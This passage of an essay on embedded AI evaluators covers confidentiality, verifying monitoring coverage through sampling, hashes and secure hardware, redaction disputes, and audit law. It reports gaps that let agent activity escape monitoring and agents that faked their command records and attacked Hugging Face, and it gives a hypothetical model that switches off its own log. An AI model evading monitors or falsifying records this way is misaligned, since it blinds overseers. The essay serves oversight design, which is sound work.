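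Company devices and secure rooms give the most protection for the least harm, provided that managers can't read the evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company with too much control over notes and records could undermine the assessment's independence. One option they mention is escrow, in which a third party holds the notes. Courts can also order notes to be disclosed, whoever holds them. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach, so a company may reasonably want to agree with an evaluator in advance on what the evaluator will do if a court demands its records.

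If a file leaks, the company can use an access log to see who opened it, though the log can't prevent the leak. The company can also use the log to infer what the evaluator is investigating. If an evaluator opens every record about one incident, managers can prepare an explanation before anyone asks for it. The company could reduce this problem by letting only its security staff read the log.

Company observers, one of the measures Reuters reported were under discussion in October, look like the worst trade-off. They might catch someone photographing a screen, but they can't stop anyone from remembering what was on it. Charnock and colleagues worry that employees will censor themselves, or move sensitive discussions elsewhere, merely because an evaluator is present. A manager listening in would make that much worse. An observer who watches the secure room but stays out of interviews would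 avoid most of the harm.

A ban on working for two companies at once can cover individual evaluators or whole organisations. A ban on organisations would have prevented METR from comparing four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. A ban on individuals is much less restrictive, but it protects secrets only if colleagues on different projects don't share them with each other.

METR, which evaluates AI models, has published its precautions against leaks. It says that only the researchers assigned to an unreleased model can generate or read its outputs, and that each evaluation has its own private copy of the code. New staff go through background checks and one-to-one training with mock questioning. METR logs slips and near misses, and in its policy it warns about easily overlooked ones, such as a revealing calendar entry on the screen outside a meeting room or a bet on a prediction market.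 Even a denial can leak information, because if staff said they had no access to one company's model, people could draw conclusions when staff declined to answer about another's.

METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an auditor checked whether its security controls were suitably designed as of a particular date, but not whether they worked over the following months. Apollo Research likewise limits sensitive information to as few people as is practical. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, which mainly protects the public from a biased report.

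A waiting period can discourage evaluators from favoring a future employer, or it can keep them from taking secrets to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point to US laws that make certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined, and that set a similar limit on senior auditors joining their clients. These laws discourage an examiner from going easy on a future employer, but they don't prevent the examiner from joining the bank's competitor, which is what an AI company fears. A separate clause would have to cover that, and California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. The company or the evaluator might also have to pay people while they wait, or few experts would sign.

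Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators under strong enough restrictions could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made a similar point in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, noting that AI developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. But they also doubted whether a company could give visiting auditors as much reason to follow its rules as it gives its own staff, unless the law backed those rules.

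### How other fields do it

In a patent lawsuit, a company may have to show its source code to a rival's lawyers. Under a model order from the federal court for Northern California, the owner puts the code on a secured computer with no internet connection, usually at its own lawyers' office. The other side's lawyers and experts can read and search the code there, but cannot copy it to another device. They may ask for paper copies of short passages that they need for court documents. The owner may watch the reviewers, but only to make sure that nobody copies the code. The reviewers keep a record of who has seen it.

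In a lawsuit, the rival's engineers normally never see the code, and the owner can object to a particular outside expert. If the two sides can't agree, a judge decides. AI companies mostly make such decisions themselves. Casper and colleagues recommended something closer to the court's approach, in which a developer could object to an auditor's specific request and someone would rule on the objection.

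**Mergers.** Two competitors that plan to merge want to study each other's prices and customers, but competition law limits what they may share before the deal closes. They can appoint a "clean team", often outside consultants and lawyers, to look at both companies' figures and give the managers only totals or conclusions. The team works in a physical or digital "clean room", which Charnock and colleagues describe as recording who enters and letting no material out.

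An AI evaluator could work in much the same way, seeing the details but passing on only the answer. Merging companies both have strong reason to want an accurate answer, because they are about to spend money based on it. But an AI company may prefer a reassuring one, so it should not be the only party that chooses the team or the question.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get lockable offices and read-only access to a bank's systems. A permanent examiner sees ordinary work as it happens, so the bank has no chance to tidy up before a visit.

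Bank examiners keep most of what they learn confidential. This works because a regulator can order a bank to fix a problem without telling the public. An AI evaluator like METR can't order a company like Anthropic to do anything, so it would have very little influence if it were as discreet as a bank examiner.

**Arms control.** The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of sites that may contain legitimate military or commercial secrets. Under the treaty, one member country can demand a "challenge inspection" of another. The rules for "managed access" let the host put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may restrict sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, so inspectors learn little else about an industrial process. It may also ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, but the inspectors choose which.

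Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules, a country that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. AI companies could adopt the same duty. A company that didn't want to reveal a training method could let the evaluator test models from before and after its use. Nobody knows how well managed access would work in a challenge inspection of a country determined to cheat, because no country requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

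### Testing specific claims

Managed access protects secrets by narrowing the question an inspector has to answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. The developer makes safety claims, which are specific, checkable statements about its models or safeguards, and embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify them. The claim determines what the evaluator needs to see. An evaluator checking whether a company monitors its AI agents needs the monitoring records, but not the recipe for training the model.

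Apollo's pilot at OpenAI applies this approach to models that might subvert human control. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. No model attempted it while the company was using models internally.
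4. The company would detect reasoning about it.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, break monitoring down into six narrower claims. (Marius Hobbhahn is Apollo's chief executive.) The first is that monitors run everywhere the company uses AI internally. Another is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred. A third is that the monitors themselves are trusted, which is not obvious when developers often build them from their own models.

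The approach also makes disputes easier to settle, since both sides know in advance what would count as failure. But an evaluator who tests only the listed claims may miss a danger that nobody thought to list. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to look for such "unknown unknowns" as well. Anthropic has also set a broader goal than verifying claims. It wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

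### A worked example

Suppose a company says that it monitors at least 99% of its internal AI sessions, where a session is one run of a model on a task. An evaluator draws 300 sessions at random from the company's log, checks each one on a company computer, and finds that a monitor ran on all 300.

If the true unmonitored share is *p*, the chance that one randomly chosen session was monitored is 1 − *p*. The chance that all 300 were is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

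| True unmonitored share | Chance that all 300 sessions were monitored |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A company that left 1% or more of its sessions unmonitored would therefore have less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean sample. The evaluator can report a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the unmonitored share, which is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. This is good evidence for the company's claim but not proof, since a company with 1.5% of its sessions unmonitored would still pass about once in a hundred tries.

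One unmonitored session among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, too high to support the claim. To allow for one failure, an evaluator would have to plan to sample 473 sessions.

The evaluator leaves with one number and doesn't need to know what the model was working on, so the company can hide everything in each record except the session's identity and the evidence that a monitor ran. Sampling can also protect more sensitive material. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo's argument that training data is mainly a concern when a developer shares it in bulk, so sharing a small sample does the developer relatively little harm.

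The calculation is valid only if every session had the same chance of selection. Suppose the company ran 10,000 sessions and left 2,000 of them unmonitored. If an employee picks 300 from the other 8,000, the evaluator will find no failures and calculate the same upper bound of 1%, even though 20% of sessions were unmonitored. An honest employee may do this by exporting the most convenient records, which come from the company's best-run system. The evaluator should therefore choose the sessions, using random numbers that the company cannot predict.

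An incomplete log is harder to deal with. Suppose the log lists 100,000 sessions, all monitored, but one team ran another 10,000 unmonitored sessions on a separate system that didn't send records to the log. The company failed to monitor about 9% of its sessions, but an evaluator who read the entire log would find none of the unmonitored ones. This could easily happen by accident, because the same fault can keep a session out of both the monitoring system and the log.

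Both companies that have let evaluators examine their monitoring have had gaps of roughly this kind. At Anthropic, METR found that the internal monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity, so the monitoring no longer covered it. The monitoring also missed subagents, the helpers an agent can start. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a sample of labelled sessions would probably not have revealed it.

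In an investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts of the Hugging Face incident, because some runs ended early and some of the agents' working environments reset. The agents had also learned to fake the records of their commands. Charnock and colleagues report that this affected roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. A monitor that read one of those transcripts would count as having covered the session, even though the record did not match what the agent did.

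A high monitoring rate can also be accurate but misleading, because the unmonitored share may include the most dangerous work. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic escapes monitoring. But the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which the agents attacked Hugging Face. An evaluator should therefore draw separate samples from the most dangerous kinds of work, such as cybersecurity tests and sessions with access to model weights. To check the 0.1% figure itself, an evaluator would need to sample about 3,000 sessions and find that all of them were monitored.

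Sampling is weaker still as evidence for Apollo's claim that no model attempted subversion in internal use. If a company ran a million sessions, there could be thousands of attempts even if a sample of 300 sessions contained none. The evaluator would have to search far more of the records, which takes time and money. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in model usage fees. Much of that analysis depended on AI agents that were often unreliable.

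### Fixing the log in advance

A company could also alter its log once it knew which sessions the evaluator had chosen. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, makes such tampering easy to detect. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single entry in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The check would work like this:

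1. The company calculates the fingerprint of its whole log and gives it to the evaluator.
2. The evaluator picks 300 sessions at random.
3. The company shows the evaluator the entries for those sessions.
4. The evaluator checks that the entries match the fingerprint.

If the company changes an entry from "unmonitored" to "monitored" after handing over the fingerprint, the entry will no longer match. The evaluator can check this without a copy of the whole log. The company can build a Merkle tree by calculating a fingerprint for each entry, combining the fingerprints in pairs, and repeating until only one is left. It can then prove that any entry belongs to the log by supplying a few intermediate fingerprints. These do not reveal the other entries if the company adds random characters to each entry before calculating its fingerprint.

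But the company calculates the fingerprint from whatever log it has. The fingerprint will be valid even if 10,000 sessions never entered the log, or if an entry was false when the company first recorded it.

To find sessions missing from the log, the evaluator needs a second record that the company keeps for another purpose, such as the hours its processors ran. If the processors ran for 1.1 million hours and the logged sessions account for only a million, the evaluator can ask what used the rest. This requires good records of computing use, and METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they keep them. The evaluator can also start sessions in as many different ways as possible and check whether they all appear in the log. Engineers may know of systems that the log leaves out. These checks require broader access than the original question about 300 sessions seemed to need.

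How thorough the check needs to be depends on how much the evaluator trusts the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that would withstand deception. A sample from the company's own log is useful when the main worry is an honest mistake in its figures, but a company that set out to deceive could pass the test by leaving out its worst sessions.

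### Remote access without the weights

An evaluator sometimes needs to examine a model's internals as well as the company's records. Casper and colleagues describe a way to do this remotely, which they call "de facto white-box" access. The evaluator sends instructions to the company's servers, which run the test on the real model and return the results, so the weights never leave the servers. OpenAI already sold a similar service that let customers train GPT-3.5 further without seeing its weights. Evaluators can use further training to check whether a model still has harmful abilities that its developer tried to remove.

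However, the results can leak the model. If a test returns a weight multiplied by a signal that the evaluator knows, the evaluator can divide the result by the signal to get the weight. Casper and colleagues warned that such results may allow someone to reconstruct a model's weights, although sharing a small subset of them is unlikely to be a serious risk. They considered it an open research problem to design a service that was both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

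Under one proposal, evaluators would develop their tests on a mock model, and the company would then run those tests on the real one. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) objects that the company would have to see and approve all of the evaluator's code. The evaluator also has a secret to protect, because a company that knows the test can prepare the model for it, either on purpose or by accidentally letting the questions into its training data.

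Encryption could in principle hide both. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting them, and secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Both are much slower than ordinary computing, which is a serious drawback for models that are already expensive to run.

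### Secure hardware

Secure hardware is faster. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. The company and the evaluator first agree on the program that will run the test. The company loads its model and the evaluator loads the questions. The enclave runs the program, releases the result they agreed to share, and issues a certificate showing which program it ran.

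*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute supplied code that used a set of biology questions. Once everything was in place, the evaluation took less than two hours. But nothing in the trial was secret. The questions were public, and the model was GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards that OpenAI had published in 2019. The trial showed that the procedure worked, but not that a company would trust it with a valuable model.

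Google has since done so. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the test, in which AVERI, OpenMined and others took part. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, which ran in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. The test questions were selected from the private part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The weights, the questions and the code that runs the model all stayed secret. This improved on an earlier demonstration in which, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy*, evaluators could see a model's architecture but not its weights.

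Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, and Google hosted the test on its own cloud. A frontier company's largest model would need many chips working together, so setting up such a test could cost much more. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker, and security researchers have found ways to break into several kinds of secure hardware.

Even a perfect enclave could check only what the agreed program tests. Its certificate can show that a particular model gave particular answers, but not that the company uses the same model in its products or its own research. A fingerprint of the weights would help if an evaluator could compare it with that of the model on the company's working servers. The enclave also cannot show whether employees act on warnings from their monitors. For now, the method is best suited to secret benchmarks, such as questions about biological weapons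 that a government would not want to show to a company.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In the worked example, the company could give the evaluator the fingerprint of its log and then prove that at least 99% of the entries record a monitor. The evaluator would see none of the entries, and there would be no sampling error because the proof would cover the whole log.

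Proving a statement about a log is fairly simple, but proving one about a large AI model is much harder because producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy* points out that two 2024 proposals for auditing AI with zero-knowledge proofs both assume the company can see the whole audit. That is harmless when the audit checks what share of sessions the company monitored, but it would spoil a test that depends on secret questions.

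A proof about the log has the same weakness as a fingerprint. It would show that the company counted the log's entries correctly, but someone would still have to check whether any sessions were missing and whether the monitors had run.

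## Who should decide what an evaluator may publish?

An evaluator working inside a company will learn some of its secrets despite any safeguards, and someone has to decide which of them stay out of the report. The company is the best judge of what a rival could use, but it also has the most to gain from hiding bad news. A sensible division would let the evaluator control its conclusions, let the company propose cuts on a few narrow grounds, and have someone independent of both settle disagreements. No US law sets up such a system. Only Illinois has passed a law requiring frontier AI companies to admit an outside auditor, starting in 2028, and that law lets the company make the redactions.

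### Four possible deciders

The company knows its own secrets. An evaluator may not realise that publishing the length of a training run would let a rival work out how much computing power the company had used, whereas the company's engineers would see this at once. The company also has duties to customers and suppliers whose information appears in its records. These are good reasons to let it read a draft and propose cuts, but not to let it make the final decision, because the managers who judge whether a passage is too sensitive may be the ones it would embarrass.

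This problem remains even if the company uses its power sparingly. In March, Anthropic reviewed METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) before publication, under an agreement that let Anthropic redact sensitive information or veto the whole document. The only result was that METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between two models. But evaluators who know that a company can block their work have a reason to soften it before they submit it, and readers can't tell whether they have. METR wrote that it wanted future reviews to allow only redactions, as its newer agreement with Anthropic does.

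The evaluator should decide, because it knows which facts its conclusions depend on and is less likely than the company to remove something essential. Readers also have more reason to trust criticism of a company if the company did not have to approve it. The main objection is that an evaluator could publish a training method it wrongly judged harmless, and nobody could undo the mistake.

**A neutral third party**, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, would have no stake in whether a passage is published. Courts already settle disputes over confidential documents this way. But few people without ties to the industry understand both trade secrets and AI training. The arbiter could also leak the secret, and a slow ruling could delay a report until the company had replaced the model. Both sides could reduce these risks by choosing the arbiter before the evaluation begins and showing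 that person only the disputed passages.

**A regulator that sees the full report** can act on a finding that nobody should publish. If an evaluator discovers how to switch off a company's monitoring, the regulator can order a repair without revealing the method to attackers. But if the regulator keeps the report secret, the public can't easily tell whether it has acted. Governments also have aims of their own. Washington, for example, asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. And an agency that stored the secrets of every frontier AI company would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

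### What evaluators have asked for

On 18 September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators, twelve research organisations published an open letter setting five conditions for embedding them. More than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, signed the letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

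1. **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them. Payment must not depend on the findings. Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and keep "full editorial control".
2. **Different viewpoints.** A company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
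3. **Openness.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They should also be able to speak directly to the company's board.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** A company should not sue evaluators over unflattering conclusions, and their funding should be secure enough to survive a critical report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, and talk to staff privately.

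Under the third condition, a company could still ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Without the time limit, a company that couldn't justify a redaction might prolong the dispute instead. Anthropic's current terms for METR come fairly close to meeting this condition, while OpenAI's ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models does not.

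If a company calls a passage a critical secret and the evaluator disagrees, the letter does not say who decides. The company's redactions are only suggestions if the evaluator has the final say, but letting the company decide creates a large exception to "full editorial control".

Some of the signatories work for evaluators, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, so the letter is partly one side's opening position in a negotiation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questions whether the forum's members are independent at all. It links many of them to donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that has heavily funded AI safety, and finds that the same people move between evaluators, AI companies and those donors. Bak-Coleman also disagrees with many evaluators about AI risk, dismissing warnings that AI could destroy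 humanity as "crank claims", but a reader can take those warnings seriously and still want to know who funds the people issuing them.

The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister co-founded the company he is testing. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary, plus shares. He worries that he would lose the job and any future invitations if he wrote a critical report, so he writes a favourable one.

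The story is exaggerated, but it shows a weakness in any system that deals only with redactions. This evaluator had full editorial control, and nobody removed a word. A stricter standard could require him to disclose the job offer or withdraw. It could do much less about his hope of being invited back, which every evaluator shares as long as companies choose whom to admit.

### Why access is not enough

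Brookings responded to the companies' promises of access by asking how to make sure the results are useful. An evaluator can see everything a company has and still learn little if the company never ran a test that could have shown a problem.

In its March review, METR examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and it reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's access to confidential material did not make this small opinion survey a strong test, and METR recommended that Anthropic develop more rigorous tests of what the model could not do.

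The survey was also weaker than it sounded. Three of the 16 had originally answered that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. METR found the original answers in a document Anthropic had published. If Anthropic had treated those answers as confidential, the public would have seen only the final count of 0 of 16.

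A report has to include enough of the evidence for readers to judge its strength. At a minimum, it should state what the evaluator or the company tested, how many times, and what result would have counted against the company. Rivals can seldom do much with these facts, but they are easily lost in redaction because they often appear in the same paragraph as a description of the method.

### Stating whether a redaction mattered

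When a company does remove something, METR tries to tell readers how much they have lost. In the March review it assessed the redactions in Anthropic's own report by asking four questions:

- What did the company remove, in general terms?
- Is the public reason for removing it correct?
- Does the cut strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Does the missing text bear on any of METR's disagreements with the report?

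The answers were mostly favourable to Anthropic, but METR thought the company could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. It also thought that a cut Anthropic had made for "public safety reasons" was partly meant to protect operational security. METR said the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions. It also said the information missing from the criticism it had reworded in its own review was "not load-bearing" for any major conclusion.

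METR also marked where confidential information had changed its mind. It initially had a significant objection to Anthropic's evidence that training did not reward the model for seeking power. It reduced this to a minor objection after Anthropic privately shared more results from an automated scan of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. METR told readers that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that Anthropic had checked those by hand. Readers can't inspect the scan, but they know that METR's opinion partly depends on it and can discount that opinion.

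Anthropic revised its report in response to the first draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended the first review, because it covered the report as METR originally received it. Publishing only the second review would have made Anthropic's original report look better than it was.

In its *Frontier Risk Report* in May, METR stated in a single sentence that, except where the report noted otherwise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not redacted information important to its conclusions. METR had to make a much less reassuring statement about the heavily redacted autumn study of Anthropic's research speed. That statement makes the earlier, reassuring ones more believable, because METR has shown that it will tell readers when a redaction matters.

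METR can state whether a redacted passage mattered to its own conclusions, but a reader who disagrees with METR may need different evidence. Suppose an evaluator judges a model safe because it failed a hacking test, and treats a redacted passage about monitoring as unimportant. An expert who doubts that the test shows the model is safe would consider the monitoring crucial. Evaluators should therefore describe the subject of every redaction, including those they consider unimportant.

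### A worked example of a redaction

Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's new model sometimes switches off the log of its own activity. The problem became much worse after the company changed its training method, which is a valuable trade secret. The company asks the evaluator to remove the method from its report.

| Part of the report | Evaluator's draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
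| Training method | A full description, with the formula for the reward | Removed |
| Finding | The model switched off its log in 60 of 1,000 test tasks, up from 5 of 1,000 before the change in training | The same |
| Severity | High, because monitors cannot review work that has no log | The same |
| Notice of removal | None | "The company removed one paragraph describing a training method, as a trade secret. We have read it and agree." |
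| Effect of removal | None | "The finding does not depend on this paragraph. Our explanation of the cause does." |

A rival learns that some change in training made the model twelve times as likely to switch off its log, but not which change. Other developers can test their own models for the same fault. Readers know how serious the problem is and that they have to trust the evaluator about its cause.

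The company might also want to remove the figure of 5 in 1,000, arguing that it describes an older model. The report would then be accurate but misleading, because readers would learn that the model switches off its log in 6% of tasks but not that training had made this more common. If the exact figures revealed confidential information, the evaluator could instead write that the model does this "at least ten times as often" as the older one.

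A harder problem is that another company may be using the same method without knowing about the fault. The published finding gives it a reason to check, but only if someone there reads the report and takes it seriously. A regulator with the full text could ask each developer whether it uses such a method and require those that do to run the test.

### What the law requires

American law mostly deals with redactions in documents that companies write themselves. An evaluator's right to publish its own report still depends on its contract.

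| Rules | Start date | Must a company admit an outside evaluator? | Who decides what the public sees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No | The company, which must describe and justify its cuts |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | The company, on the same conditions |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2028 for audits | Yes, an auditor every year | The company, on the same conditions |
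| EU AI Act | August 2026 for official evaluations | Yes, if the European Commission decides to evaluate a model | Officials, who must protect trade secrets |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | Yes, with exceptions, but only if the company has signed | The company, for the public summary |
| US federal framework | June 2026 | No | Unclear |

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. *California § 22757.12* (Counsel Stack, 2025) lets a developer make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for five years. Keeping the text is useful because a court or investigator could later check whether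 the public justification was true.

SB 53 doesn't require any company to admit an evaluator. A company's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its report on a new model must summarise how far they were involved. A company that used no third parties could comply by saying so. According to an analysis written for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

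It's also unclear how strong the justification for a redaction has to be. In a law review post, Andrea Martinez points out that a developer could defend redacting other companies' secrets by arguing that state or federal law requires it, and that developers can't be sure how much redaction is justified. But the same section of the statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that removed a test failure from a paragraph and left only the reassuring half might break that rule, even if the failure involved a trade secret.

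The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and its redaction rules match California's almost word for word. It also calls for companies to describe their use of third parties but doesn't require them to use any. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official text of the code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

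Illinois's governor signed a stronger law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

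The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company may make the auditor read the materials on its premises, restrict notes and copies, and require confidentiality. The law therefore lets companies guard against leaks by controlling how the auditor handles secrets, but not by withholding them. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

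The rules on publication are much weaker. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions". The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the company can still make the permitted redactions if they ask for access to the report. It must describe and justify its redactions, and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. But the audit provisions give the auditor no procedure for contesting a redaction, and no right to tell readers that it removed something important.

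The audit also covers only whether the company obeyed the law, including the promises in its own safety framework, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and such a pass would be a good example. Illinois also needs to know how dangerous the models are.

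The company also chooses and pays its auditor. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that auditors have reputations to protect, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But Andersen's reputation did not stop it from approving those accounts, so the example equally supports the worry that concern for reputation won't keep an auditor honest.

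California is trying to improve the supply of auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the governor signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry by 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. Neither law appears to require a frontier AI company to hire an auditor, but lawmakers in California or another state could later use the registry to help decide who counts as independent.

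Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Officials may ask only for data strictly necessary to assess risk or use their powers, and must delete the data when they no longer need them. The article limits what officials may do with the secrets they see, but gives companies no general right to withhold them.

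Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model when other information is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine. But the Commission has to decide to use this power, and Article 92 doesn't guarantee regular inspections of every model.

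The EU's code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it promise to use independent evaluators unless one of its exceptions applies. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Signatories also promise to give the EU's AI Office unredacted reports on each model, except where national security law requires redactions. The public may get a summary that leaves out sensitive commercial information. This is better than the Illinois arrangement because the regulator can compare the summary with the original.

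A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, though the article's title calls the system de facto licensing. The framework concerns government access, so it doesn't oblige a company to admit a private evaluator such as METR.

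### How regulators keep the secrets they receive

US agencies have handled trade secrets for decades, and the Supreme Court considered what duties agencies have to the owners of those secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on their effects on health and the environment. It sued over legal provisions that let the agency publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

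The court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may have to pay if it takes one. Whether it had to pay Monsanto depended on which protections the law guaranteed when the company submitted its data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law had promised | Could Monsanto claim compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data the company had marked as trade secrets | Possibly, if the agency broke the promise |
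| After September 1978 | Notice that the agency could use and disclose the data under the new rules | No, if the agency followed those rules |

In 1978, Congress changed the rules so that the public could learn about a pesticide's safety, while details of how companies made it generally stayed secret. The worked example divides information the same way, with readers learning what the model did but not how the company trained it. A legislature could require AI companies to disclose safety findings on similar terms, as long as it announced the rule before the companies handed over the information.

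The Monsanto precedent has limits, because Monsanto received permission to sell its pesticides in return for the data, whereas AI companies don't generally need a licence to release a model. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes, because the law would have taken the tobacco companies' trade secrets without compensation. A law that made AI companies publish their training recipes might fail for the same reason, but one that required publishing only findings and their severity would be much easier to defend, since it would leave most of the secrets' value intact.

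Agencies also have a procedure for disagreements with companies over what to release. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Under a 1987 executive order, an agency must generally notify a company and give it time to object when considering the release of information the company has marked as confidential. The agency can overrule the objection, but it must explain why in writing and give the release date, so the company can go to court first.

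That system protects companies well, but it can leave the public with very little information. The FDA's assurance to Theranos, if Holmes described it accurately, protected the company's secrets without telling patients anything about its machines. The AI laws have a similar weakness. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California exempts reports of serious AI incidents from its public records law. New York and Illinois have the same exemption. All three states let officials share incident reports with other parts of government. Illinois officials must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, while New York officials may consider it.

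### Rules for settling a dispute

A company and an evaluator could adopt better rules by contract without waiting for a legislature. The most important rule is that the report must always state the finding, its severity, whether the company removed anything, and, if so, whether the evaluator thinks the removal mattered.

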